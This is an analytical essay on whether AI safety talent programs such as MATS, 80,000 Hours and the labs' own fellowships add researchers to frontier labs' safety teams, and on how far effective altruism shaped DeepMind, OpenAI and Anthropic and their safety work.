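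80,000 Hours could study its advising in the same way. It received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. By the time of its 2025 review, it had raised its standard for accepting people, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. Some of the people it turned down under the higher standard must therefore closely resemble people it advised the year before. It has contacted some rejected applicants before, in the mailing for its 2022 survey.

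MATS's analysis of returning applicants stops at the mentors' rankings. It recommends finding out which earlier cohort each person had applied to and whether mentors had ranked them then, which would make it easier to trace people who narrowly missed a place. Those who narrowly missed one in summer 2026 won't have settled careers for some time, but many of those who did in 2022 or 2023 should have by now. MATS had no central scores for those earlier cohorts, so a study of them would depend on whatever rankings the mentors kept.

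## Would someone equally able have taken the job?

Only the labs know who else applied for each safety job, so estimates of r, the chance that a lab would have filled a graduate's job with someone else, rest on indirect evidence. People in the field draw opposite conclusions from that evidence.

Those who think r is high point to the pay and the number of applicants. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 plus equity. MATS gets about 18 applications for every place, and public interest in AI has grown greatly since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts and documents about hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, so it would have to roughly triple in a year to employ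 them all.

Those who think r is low point to jobs that stay empty. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often has no suitable substitute and leaves the job unfilled. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers now say they have the money and a clear need, but "people are not at our bar". He thinks the problem is management. Some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, so they can't give a new recruit much help, and they want people who will soon be able to lead others.

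Both sides can be right. Suppose 1,000 people apply for five posts. If 12 of them meet the lab's standard, seven qualified candidates are left over, and losing one hire doesn't change the size of the team. If only four meet the standard, one post stays empty, and losing one of the four leaves two empty. The lab rejects more than 99% of applicants in both cases. To estimate r, we need to know how many applicants meet the standard for each post, which we can't infer from the total number of applicants.

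The fellowships show that a shortage can exist despite thousands of applicants. Many accept fewer than 3%, yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many also admit fewer people than they have room for. Perhaps too few applicants are good enough. But some of those rejected may be as able as those accepted, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

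Some employers hire everyone who meets their standard. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the example of Jane Street, the trading firm Neel Nanda nearly joined. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team similarly wants to hire excellent people and then adapt the team around them.

But a team inside a large company usually needs permission to grow. Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told Wiblin that his team was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Some large organisations told MATS that internal headcount rules had stopped them from growing when they clearly had the capacity. A team under such a rule is more like a British medical school, which has a fixed number of places.

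### What hiring managers report

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed, what limited their hiring, and which skills candidates lacked. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations, which included labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. It describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

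The interviewees' main problem was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, organisations try to hire people who need little supervision. They also worry about hiring the wrong person, so they trust interviews and publications less than a respected colleague's reference or their own experience of working with the candidate.

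This shortage affects junior and senior hires differently. If a team has two leads who can each supervise six juniors, and one junior turns down an offer, another can take the place. If a third lead joins, the team has room for six more juniors and can probably find them among so many applicants, which would make it seven people larger in total.

Most MATS fellows start out relatively junior. Their median age is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% have a doctorate. Some go on to lead teams. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda says that one of his former fellows, Arthur Conmy, now leads Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team and reports to him. Conmy had already written several good interpretability papers before Nanda mentored him, so he might have reached a similar job without MATS.

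Two other sources also report that employers mostly want experienced people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) looked at 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The count leaves out the labs and any job an employer filled without advertising it.

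The 2025 survey in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they expected to hire, how people could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find, had somewhat different results. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Alignment researchers were not on the list. They may have been easier to find, or few of the 38 may have run technical teams; 80,000 Hours doesn't give a breakdown. Several respondents said that a course or fellowship could teach talented people enough about AI safety for many jobs, but this didn't apply to technical research, the main work of the labs' alignment teams.

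Both organisations benefit from a finding that talent is scarce. MATS trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of its report, where it also thanks Coefficient Giving and two other funders. 80,000 Hours sent its results to newsletter readers along with a link to more than 300 vacancies. Some of the findings are more credible because they suit the organisations less. A shortage of senior staff is a weak argument for training more juniors, and MATS's interviewees said three months is often too short to tell who can work independently.

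A bigger problem is that both surveys combine the labs with nonprofits and other employers. The labs can usually outbid nonprofits, so the nonprofits are more likely to have unfilled jobs. Nonprofits' hiring difficulties are good evidence about the field as a whole, but weaker evidence about Anthropic. Neither report gives managers' answers to the most useful question, which is what they would have done if their last recruit had turned down the job.

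### Doctoral researchers and the labs' own engineers

Universities already teach much of what the labs need, and Kidd says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better at MATS.

Doctoral students may find it harder to get a reference that a lab will trust. One interviewee told MATS that academic recommendations mean little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Doctoral students may also lack the motivation that employers want. Farquhar and Shah look for people who believe that artificial general intelligence might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. An excellent machine-learning student who dismisses these ideas could not replace a MATS fellow on their team unless they relaxed that requirement.

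Since ChatGPT, though, many more students must have come across these worries without a talent program. If the programs had never existed, the labs would probably have hired more people straight from doctorates, but more slowly and with more mistakes. If so, much of the programs' contribution is better hires, the q in the earlier formula, and less of it is additional hires.

A lab's existing engineers could replace an outside hire more easily in some jobs than in others. MATS distinguishes research jobs from implementation jobs. An implementation engineer might take a promising way of reducing harmful answers and build it into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This usually takes years of software experience, and nobody can learn the company's systems from outside. The labs therefore fill these jobs mostly from their own staff, and r must be close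 to 1 for an outside graduate who gets such a job.

Jobs that suit engineers may be a growing share of safety work. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned to hire mainly engineers for its safety work at first, and invited strong software engineers with only some machine-learning background to apply. Shah also sees demand for software engineering growing relative to machine-learning research. The more safety work shifts toward engineering, the more candidates a lab can find among its own staff.

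### What the move of 150 engineers shows

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company began temporarily moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April. The wider security effort included cutting standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data, and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

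These engineers outnumbered the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic. The company can staff a security project quickly when its leaders decide to. But an engineer who is good at securing a computing cluster may not know how to design an experiment that tests whether a model is deceiving its developers, so we can learn very little about alignment jobs from the transfer.

Anthropic also moved some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They would be better substitutes for alignment researchers because they know how models learn, but they went to safeguards and security, and Anthropic doesn't say how many moved. The separate transfers reported in December 2026 did include alignment, but the published numbers cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together.

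Anthropic's leaders also made the April transfer because they thought the company's defences were falling behind. They might not make a similar transfer if one MATS fellow turned down an alignment job. The vacancy could just as easily go to another outside applicant, or stay open until the next round of hiring.

### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to begin in March 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic said that many talented engineers and researchers wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know how to move into it. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. It aimed the program mainly at mid-career people, though anyone could apply.

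More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship. It now lasts four months and doesn't require a doctorate or previous machine-learning experience. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists pay of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows were hired for safety work. This is consistent with Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, which reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts got an offer. If 150 of the 200 had finished, more than 50 would have been hired, which would make the fellowship one of Anthropic's main sources of safety staff.

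Pay and computing cost about $125,000 per fellow. At a hiring rate of 35%, Anthropic spends about $360,000 for each fellow it hires, not counting the mentors' time. That is one and a half to two years of basic pay for the Google DeepMind engineer in the advertisement. Anthropic also gets four months of research from every fellow, including those it doesn't hire, so the price looks reasonable for a company that has trouble finding good researchers.

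OpenAI's fellowship is newer, and nobody has finished it yet, so it has no hiring rate. OpenAI (2026) announced it as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a stipend, computing support and mentors from its staff. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. OpenAI may have wanted good publicity as well as researchers.

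Both fellowships have ties to programs that EA donors support. OpenAI offers its fellows desks at Constellation, which Coefficient Giving funds, and directs applicants' questions to a Constellation email address. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that OpenAI and Anthropic run their programs in collaboration with Constellation. It lists Joe Benton as a mentor through Anthropic's program, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak as mentors through OpenAI's.

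Constellation runs Astra, a five-month fellowship in which 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors work at Coefficient Giving. Staff also move between these programs. Henry Sleight built MATS's London program, worked closely with its mentors at Anthropic, and was an Astra fellow before he joined Constellation.

If every EA-funded program disappeared, the labs would lose some of the help they get in running their own programs. They could rent another office and hire recruiters without much trouble, but they would need longer to rebuild the network of people who can vouch for one another.

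### Mentors who are also employers

Many MATS mentors work at the three labs, so MATS does part of the labs' recruiting for them. According to the MATS job advertisement *Program Talent Manager*, MATS staff find out what kind of people mentors need for their projects and guide the mentors through selection.

Donors pay for the fellow's stipend, housing and computing, while the lab contributes an employee's time. A donor might reasonably ask why a charity should pay to help a company as rich as Google choose its staff.

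Most fellows end up somewhere else, which is part of the answer. Of the roughly 50 people Nanda has mentored, only about seven work at frontier labs, and some of those may be at his employer's competitors. Google DeepMind also encourages its safety staff to advise outside researchers. Farquhar and Shah say that many of the people advised this way now work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK's AI Security Institute.

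Mentors benefit too. In its review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reports that the benefits mentors mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general, and making progress on their own projects. The median mentor said MATS's research managers had helped them get 10% more done. Many mentors would therefore have a reason to take on junior researchers even without MATS, but they might take on fewer.

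When a fellow later joins a mentor's team, MATS and the lab have both contributed to the hire, so MATS can't claim all the credit. The student group and the fellowship shared credit in the same way in the invented example of Tomas.

### Would the labs have built it themselves?

Kidd remembers MATS's 2021 pilot as about five people invited from the first run of the course that later became BlueDot. Anthropic didn't start its fellowship until 2025, and OpenAI's began in 2026.

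The labs may have waited to train outsiders because MATS was already doing it at donors' expense, so this delay doesn't prove that they would not have done it themselves. Anthropic's dozen projects with outside collaborators show that its researchers wanted such help before the company had a formal program. The company could have expanded those projects sooner if it had had no other source of new people.

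A lab has less reason than a charity to train people who will go to its competitors or to nonprofits, so without MATS it might have built a smaller program, mainly for its own needs. Anthropic's experience suggests this weaker incentive is only a modest obstacle. Even if almost two thirds of its fellows don't join the company, it has expanded its fellowship from a pilot of 10 to 15 people to more than 200 in total.

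If MATS closed in 2027, Anthropic could probably replace much of what the program does for Anthropic's hiring within a year or two, especially as some MATS mentors would have more time. The nonprofits would find this much harder. In 2022, no lab had a similar fellowship ready to expand, so if MATS had closed then, fellows would more often have had to wait or find their own way into safety work.

### Before 2022 and now

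Before 2022, labs had a very small pool of candidates for safety research jobs. Very few people could get into the top doctoral programs that the field's leaders had in mind in 2018, and most of those who could had little interest in catastrophic risk.

The labs also had far fewer safety jobs then, so a small pool might have been enough to fill them. Still, if one person had been missing, a lab would often have struggled to find someone else with both the ability and the interest. It might have persuaded an ordinary machine-learning researcher to work on safety, or left the job unfilled.

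Today a lab that loses a junior candidate can choose from thousands of people who have done a fellowship. No survey measures r directly, but 0.8 or more is a reasonable guess for a junior researcher at one of the three labs in 2026. For someone ready to run a team, it could well be below 0.5. For a junior researcher in 2021, 0.5 seems plausible, though there is much less evidence. If 40 out of 100 graduates would not have entered the field without a program, they add 20 people to the labs' teams when r is 0.5 and 8 when it is 0.8.

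These guesses apply to one program at a time. For all the programs together, r must be lower than 0.8, perhaps by a lot, because many of the available substitutes came through another fellowship.

The growth of the pool also lowers f, the chance that the runner-up fills another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* counts the runner-up's freed time as a gain, an assumption that was more likely to hold when every safety organisation was short of people. A runner-up who now joins hundreds of other juniors looking for their first safety job may end up in ordinary software work.

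### If AI systems do more of the research

A lab may soon be able to replace a junior researcher without hiring anyone. Organisations told MATS that they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They also said senior engineers get much more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

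Google DeepMind now lets candidates for its safety team use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, in every engineering interview. Farquhar and Shah expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail.

Anthropic has tested whether its models can do alignment research themselves. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports encouraging results from methods that Claude developed. But the failures were narrower than those in real products, the tests of success were only proxies, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Claude might still miss a problem that nobody has learned to measure, so the lab needs people who can notice when the measurements are wrong.

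If agents take over most experiments, r could approach one for a junior who mainly carries out other people's ideas, even if no other human applies. A research lead would become harder to replace, because one person could direct far more work than they can now through a handful of junior staff. MATS's interviewees expect people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Kidd says nobody is really hiring them now, because people who are good at it usually run an organisation already.

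These are managers' forecasts. A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked. If the forecasts are right, programs will help the labs more by teaching people to choose good research questions than by teaching them to run experiments quickly. MATS's interviewees think choosing questions well is perhaps the hardest skill to develop, and a fellowship of about 12 weeks may not be long enough to teach it.

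## Would the labs have had safety teams without effective altruism?

DeepMind and OpenAI would probably have had safety teams without effective altruism, because some of their founders feared advanced AI for reasons that didn't depend on any talent program. The teams might have been smaller, though, and OpenAI's might have concentrated more on its products. Anthropic's founders and first investors had such close ties to the movement that the company might not exist without it. MATS took its first fellows in late 2021, after all three labs had hired safety researchers, so it can't be the reason any of them started doing so.

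### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on making advanced AI safe. Legg also read and commented on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum.

Legg gave LessWrong an interview in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He also thought abstract work on safety would be very shaky until people understood concretely how such a system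 would work. Someone with that view has a reason to put safety researchers inside a company trying to build one.

Hassabis had weaker ties to Yudkowsky's circle. He "was never part of the Singularity crowd", Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. But Hassabis shared the circle's belief that a single project, run by the best scientists, had the best chance of building AI safely. He also found money through the circle. According to LittleSis, a database of influential people, he met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded.

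Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was already warning people about AI, invested in DeepMind's later funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on a physics blog, describes him telling a conference in Copenhagen that AIs smarter than humans would wipe us out.

DeepMind's safety research was under way by 2016, when Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a paper on building AI agents that don't learn to resist interruption. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, describes the next few years in *What just happened?*, a very critical history written partly from memory. He writes that when he arrived at DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently founded a technical safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a secretive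 second team that tried to build it. Both had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously. The safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background.

Effective altruism could help a team like that a great deal. Legg could create the jobs, but he needed capable people who already thought the problem was real, and in 2018 a large share of those people had some connection to EA or LessWrong. Without the movement, DeepMind would probably still have had a safety team, but it might have remained very small for several years.

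### OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines smarter than people. He had also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost it to Google. In the passages that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby describes Musk as still bitter a year later, and says that he and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard the company's plans, and used them to set up a rival.

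Altman's early blog posts show a more direct link to people around EA. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. In his next post he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later ran OpenAI's safety team; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who was then building Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's institute. So effective altruists and people close to them were discussing the subject with Altman months before OpenAI existed. He might still have gone into AI without them, and Musk had his own motive, a quarrel with Google.

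OpenAI's first safety work also predated funding from the movement. In June 2016 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries about AI into experiments that machine-learning researchers could run. His co-authors included Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. Amodei joined OpenAI that year, and Christiano followed.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Amodei and Christiano already worked there, so the grant can't have created the first safety jobs. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through a partnership with OpenAI than through the money, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

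Open Philanthropy's grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. But OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, the grant was more than a fifth of it. OpenAI might still have found the money elsewhere, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

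In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned.

The movement lost most of its influence on OpenAI's board during the same period. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with EA ties, voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and left the board after he returned. OpenAI kept employing people to test for cyber and biological risks and to stop its products from causing harm, which suggests that it wants that work for its own reasons. Its work on controlling much smarter systems seems to have depended more on particular people. But Sutskever, who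 co-led the Superalignment team responsible for that work, was a machine-learning scientist who didn't come from the EA movement, so the fact that the team lasted only briefly is an imperfect measure of what EA contributed.

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. The siblings later called the company a "focused research bet" by a closely aligned team, and Dario argued that it needed models near the frontier to study their safety problems. He had long known the people who worried about AI. Ngo cites a 2014 discussion between Dario and Yudkowsky as a useful source on Dario's early views. Daniela married Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025.

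Several of the first investors had similar ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had no such connection. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the largest donors to EA causes, led a second round of $580 million. His cryptocurrency companies invested about $500 million, or about 70% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

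Ordinary investors were funding new AI companies at the time, but usually with smaller sums. Cohere, another developer of language models, raised $40 million in 2021, and Inflection raised $225 million in 2022. The Amodeis and their colleagues had built GPT-3, so they could probably have raised a similar amount. Anthropic would then have had less money for large models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google and Amazon invested billions after that.

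Anthropic's interpretability work predates the company. Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google, continued at OpenAI, and started the team at Anthropic. He has always been very curious about how networks work, but he also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so he was thinking about safety too. Some of the people who joined him early on came from effective altruism. Neel Nanda is one, and Catherine Olsson had worked for Open Philanthropy.

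Anthropic now distances itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. She may well mean it, but her statement is weaker evidence about Anthropic's origins than the list of people who funded the company in 2021 and 2022.

If Anthropic had never existed, its founders would still have worked on safety. Some would probably have stayed at OpenAI, making its safety team larger, and others might have gone back to Google or a university. Effective altruism could therefore account for nearly all of Anthropic's safety team, but its effect on the total number of safety researchers across all labs was much smaller.

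### What the dates rule out

MATS and BlueDot started about five years too late to explain the start of safety research at DeepMind or OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had made their plans before MATS existed. Both programs could still have affected teams that the labs created later. Besides filling jobs, a program can help create them, because a manager who knows that good candidates are available may ask for a new or bigger team.

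The labs also helped to create the programs. After working on DeepMind's safety team, Ngo wrote the first curriculum for the course that became BlueDot. MATS has always needed experienced researchers as mentors, and without safety teams at the labs, it would have had far fewer people to teach its fellows.

80,000 Hours was founded early enough to have helped staff the first safety teams, and it made AI its top priority in 2016, when OpenAI and DeepMind were looking for safety researchers. In 2018 it interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who had left a doctorate at Stanford and spent about six weeks preparing for his interviews at OpenAI, where he joined the safety team. His case shows that people in 80,000 Hours' audience could get into a lab quickly, but not that the organization led him there. Establishing its influence would require early employees' own accounts.

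Regulation and customer demand may explain a lot of the growth in safety staff since 2022, but much less about why the first teams existed. The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, too late to have influenced DeepMind's hiring in 2016. OpenAI had no chatbot to sell when it hired Amodei.

### Ideas, money and convictions

The talent programs are only one way the movement could have affected the labs. Its ideas may also have persuaded founders, and its donors may have paid for safety work. Some founders, however, may have reached the same conclusions on their own.

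Credit for the ideas is the hardest to assign. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion", in which smart machines would design smarter ones, and the novelist Vernor Vinge brought a similar idea to a wide audience in 1983. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the dangers by the early 2000s. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "these concerns go back decades", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He was responding to the accusation that AI companies had invented the fear of extinction for publicity.

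Some effective altruists exclude anything from before about 2011, when the movement got its name. Under that rule, EA gets no credit or blame for Legg's reading of Yudkowsky in DeepMind's first years. But effective altruists often claim GiveWell, which started in 2007, as an achievement, and a fair rule would treat both the same way. Whatever the date, the movement clearly made the ideas more influential by giving them a large student audience and, from 2015, money.

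Money is easier to trace, but investors' motives also matter. Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's conference and DeepMind, but he was not an effective altruist. *Book review* reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Moskovitz and Tallinn are stronger examples of investors who were thinking about catastrophic risk.

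The table gives rough guesses at what would have happened if more and more of the movement had been missing. The last two rows are based on little evidence.

| What one removes | The labs | Their safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, BlueDot and later programs | All three still exist | The original teams still exist, and later growth is slower |
| All talent programs, including 80,000 Hours and student groups | All three probably still exist | Early teams are smaller and hire more ordinary machine-learning researchers |
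| EA donors and investors as well | DeepMind and OpenAI probably still exist, while Anthropic is smaller, later or absent | Some of Anthropic's staff work on safety at OpenAI |
| The older ideas of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong as well | DeepMind may have different investors, and OpenAI may never start | Most safety staff work on misuse and product problems |

The rows also show why people who agree about the history can disagree about whether "effective altruism" created the teams. They can reasonably answer no if they mean only the programs, or yes if they include Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

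### Safety work that companies need anyway

A language model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use because it continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came out of safety research. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

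Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. The paper, whose authors included Christiano, Amodei, Leike and Legg, tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano saw such work as a first step towards supervising systems that people can't easily check. But it soon proved very useful for products. Discussing DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, Hassabis told Mallaby, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," a remark that Ngo quotes.

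Ngo thinks someone with unusual foresight who only wanted more capable AI would have done nearly the same engineering. He traces ChatGPT to InstructGPT, which used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and to WebGPT, a system that browsed the internet. A researcher who was around the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Some safety-minded researchers had joined WebGPT because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest.

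If he is right, every serious AI company would eventually have hired people to do this part of "alignment", whatever its founders believed. That would mean the movement had less effect on the size of today's teams. His argument also supports the much less flattering claim that safety researchers made AI commercially attractive sooner.

Christiano disputes how much RLHF mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size. He thinks the larger model had that simpler training, but the headline comparison in OpenAI's paper is with GPT-3 without that training, so it can't show that RLHF was much better than training on good examples. Ngo also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had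 no RLHF and sometimes gave unhinged answers. That is suggestive, though Microsoft's system differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

Companies also need to stop customers from doing embarrassing or illegal things. Early filtering work at OpenAI began because people were using its models through the game *AI Dungeon* to write pornography, including pornography about children. Ngo says a team under Lilian Weng later built guardrails and monitoring for OpenAI's products. Social-media companies already had "trust and safety" departments for similar problems, and AI companies borrowed the name.

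Customer demand is a weaker explanation for other safety work. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker tests whether future versions might deceive their developers. Interpretability may help engineers fix a product, but Anthropic was paying for it long before it had commercial use. Tests for biological and cyber misuse are an intermediate case, because companies have obvious legal and political reasons not to help with an attack. The movement probably made the most difference to research on systems that didn't exist yet, and the least to filters for products already on sale.

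### Developers with weaker ties to EA

If companies that had less to do with effective altruism have similar safety teams, the labs would probably have had theirs anyway.

Microsoft has had an AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, since 2018. In May 2023 Microsoft said that nearly 350 of its employees worked on "responsible AI", just over a third of them full time. That would be a large team at any lab, but its work centred on fairness, privacy, security and harmful content. The company had also recently cut a smaller team that worked on ethics. Microsoft's example is good evidence that a large software firm will pay for safety in a broad sense, but weaker evidence that such a firm would have hired people to study deceptive AI in 2016.

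Meta split up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI, but it kept releasing tools that filter a model's inputs and outputs. In February 2025 it published a framework for deciding when a model posed too much cyber, chemical or biological risk. Summer Yue, who came from Scale AI, later became director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for most of this time, was a well-known critic of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, so the company had little reason to copy DeepMind's early safety team.

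xAI is an especially useful case because Musk founded it. He had feared AI for about a decade by then, and he appointed Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy, as an adviser. Yet the count by Glass.ai reportedly found only two or three safety staff there. A founder's fear of AI is evidently not enough to produce a large team. Legg and the Amodeis also cared enough to hire people for the work, and they could find people who wanted to do it.

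Mistral, the French developer, began selling a content moderation tool in 2024. In May of that year, it and the Chinese company Zhipu joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in promising governments that they would publish plans for managing severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate promises about red-teaming and the internal organisation of safety work. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to publish how many people they employ on safety, and readers can infer little from these promises about how many people at each company work on alignment.

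The Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on safety in summer 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The order fits the view that ties to the movement led to more safety work. But Tallinn co-founded the institute, and its index rewards the kinds of work that people like him think important, so a company that spent heavily on privacy or preventing bias could get a poor grade.

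DeepSeek and Mistral are also younger than DeepMind and had far fewer employees than the largest American companies, so they might have had small safety teams whatever their founders believed. Researchers who worry about extinction prefer to work with others who share that worry, so Anthropic attracts some who would otherwise have applied to Meta. This makes the gap between the two companies' safety teams larger than the movement's effect on the total number of safety researchers.

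Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Meta and Mistral understates effective altruism's effect, because the movement and the three labs also influenced Meta and Mistral. Both companies could read the three labs' papers on RLHF, and Meta adopted its safety framework after the three labs had published theirs. The governments that asked for such frameworks had listened to advisers from the movement. No large developer was isolated from these ideas, so no comparison can show directly what the three labs would have done without them.

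A large AI company with weak ties to EA will usually have people who work on harmful outputs, security and misuse. It seems much less likely to have a substantial alignment or interpretability team, at least until its rivals do, unless it has an unusual founder or a group of researchers who insist on one.

### Who has to answer for the labs?

Anyone who credits effective altruism with the safety teams also has to decide whether it is responsible for the companies that employ them. Commenters argued about this in 2026 under Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, on a loose reading, results of efforts to get people working on extinction risk. The commenter said those efforts have "probably been strongly net negative to date" if one counts the labs, but that it wasn't clear one should.

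Two replies accepted that harms and benefits should be counted consistently but disputed the net effect. One argued that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of altruistic concern about AI and a community that people now turn to for advice on what to do about it. The writer thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but still found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect was strongly negative.

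The other reply attributed similar reasons to Habryka, who runs LessWrong, but took a firmer position. It argued that without the movement, AI would have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have faced the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". It also argued that any further speed-up from today's programs must be small, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now invest in AI.

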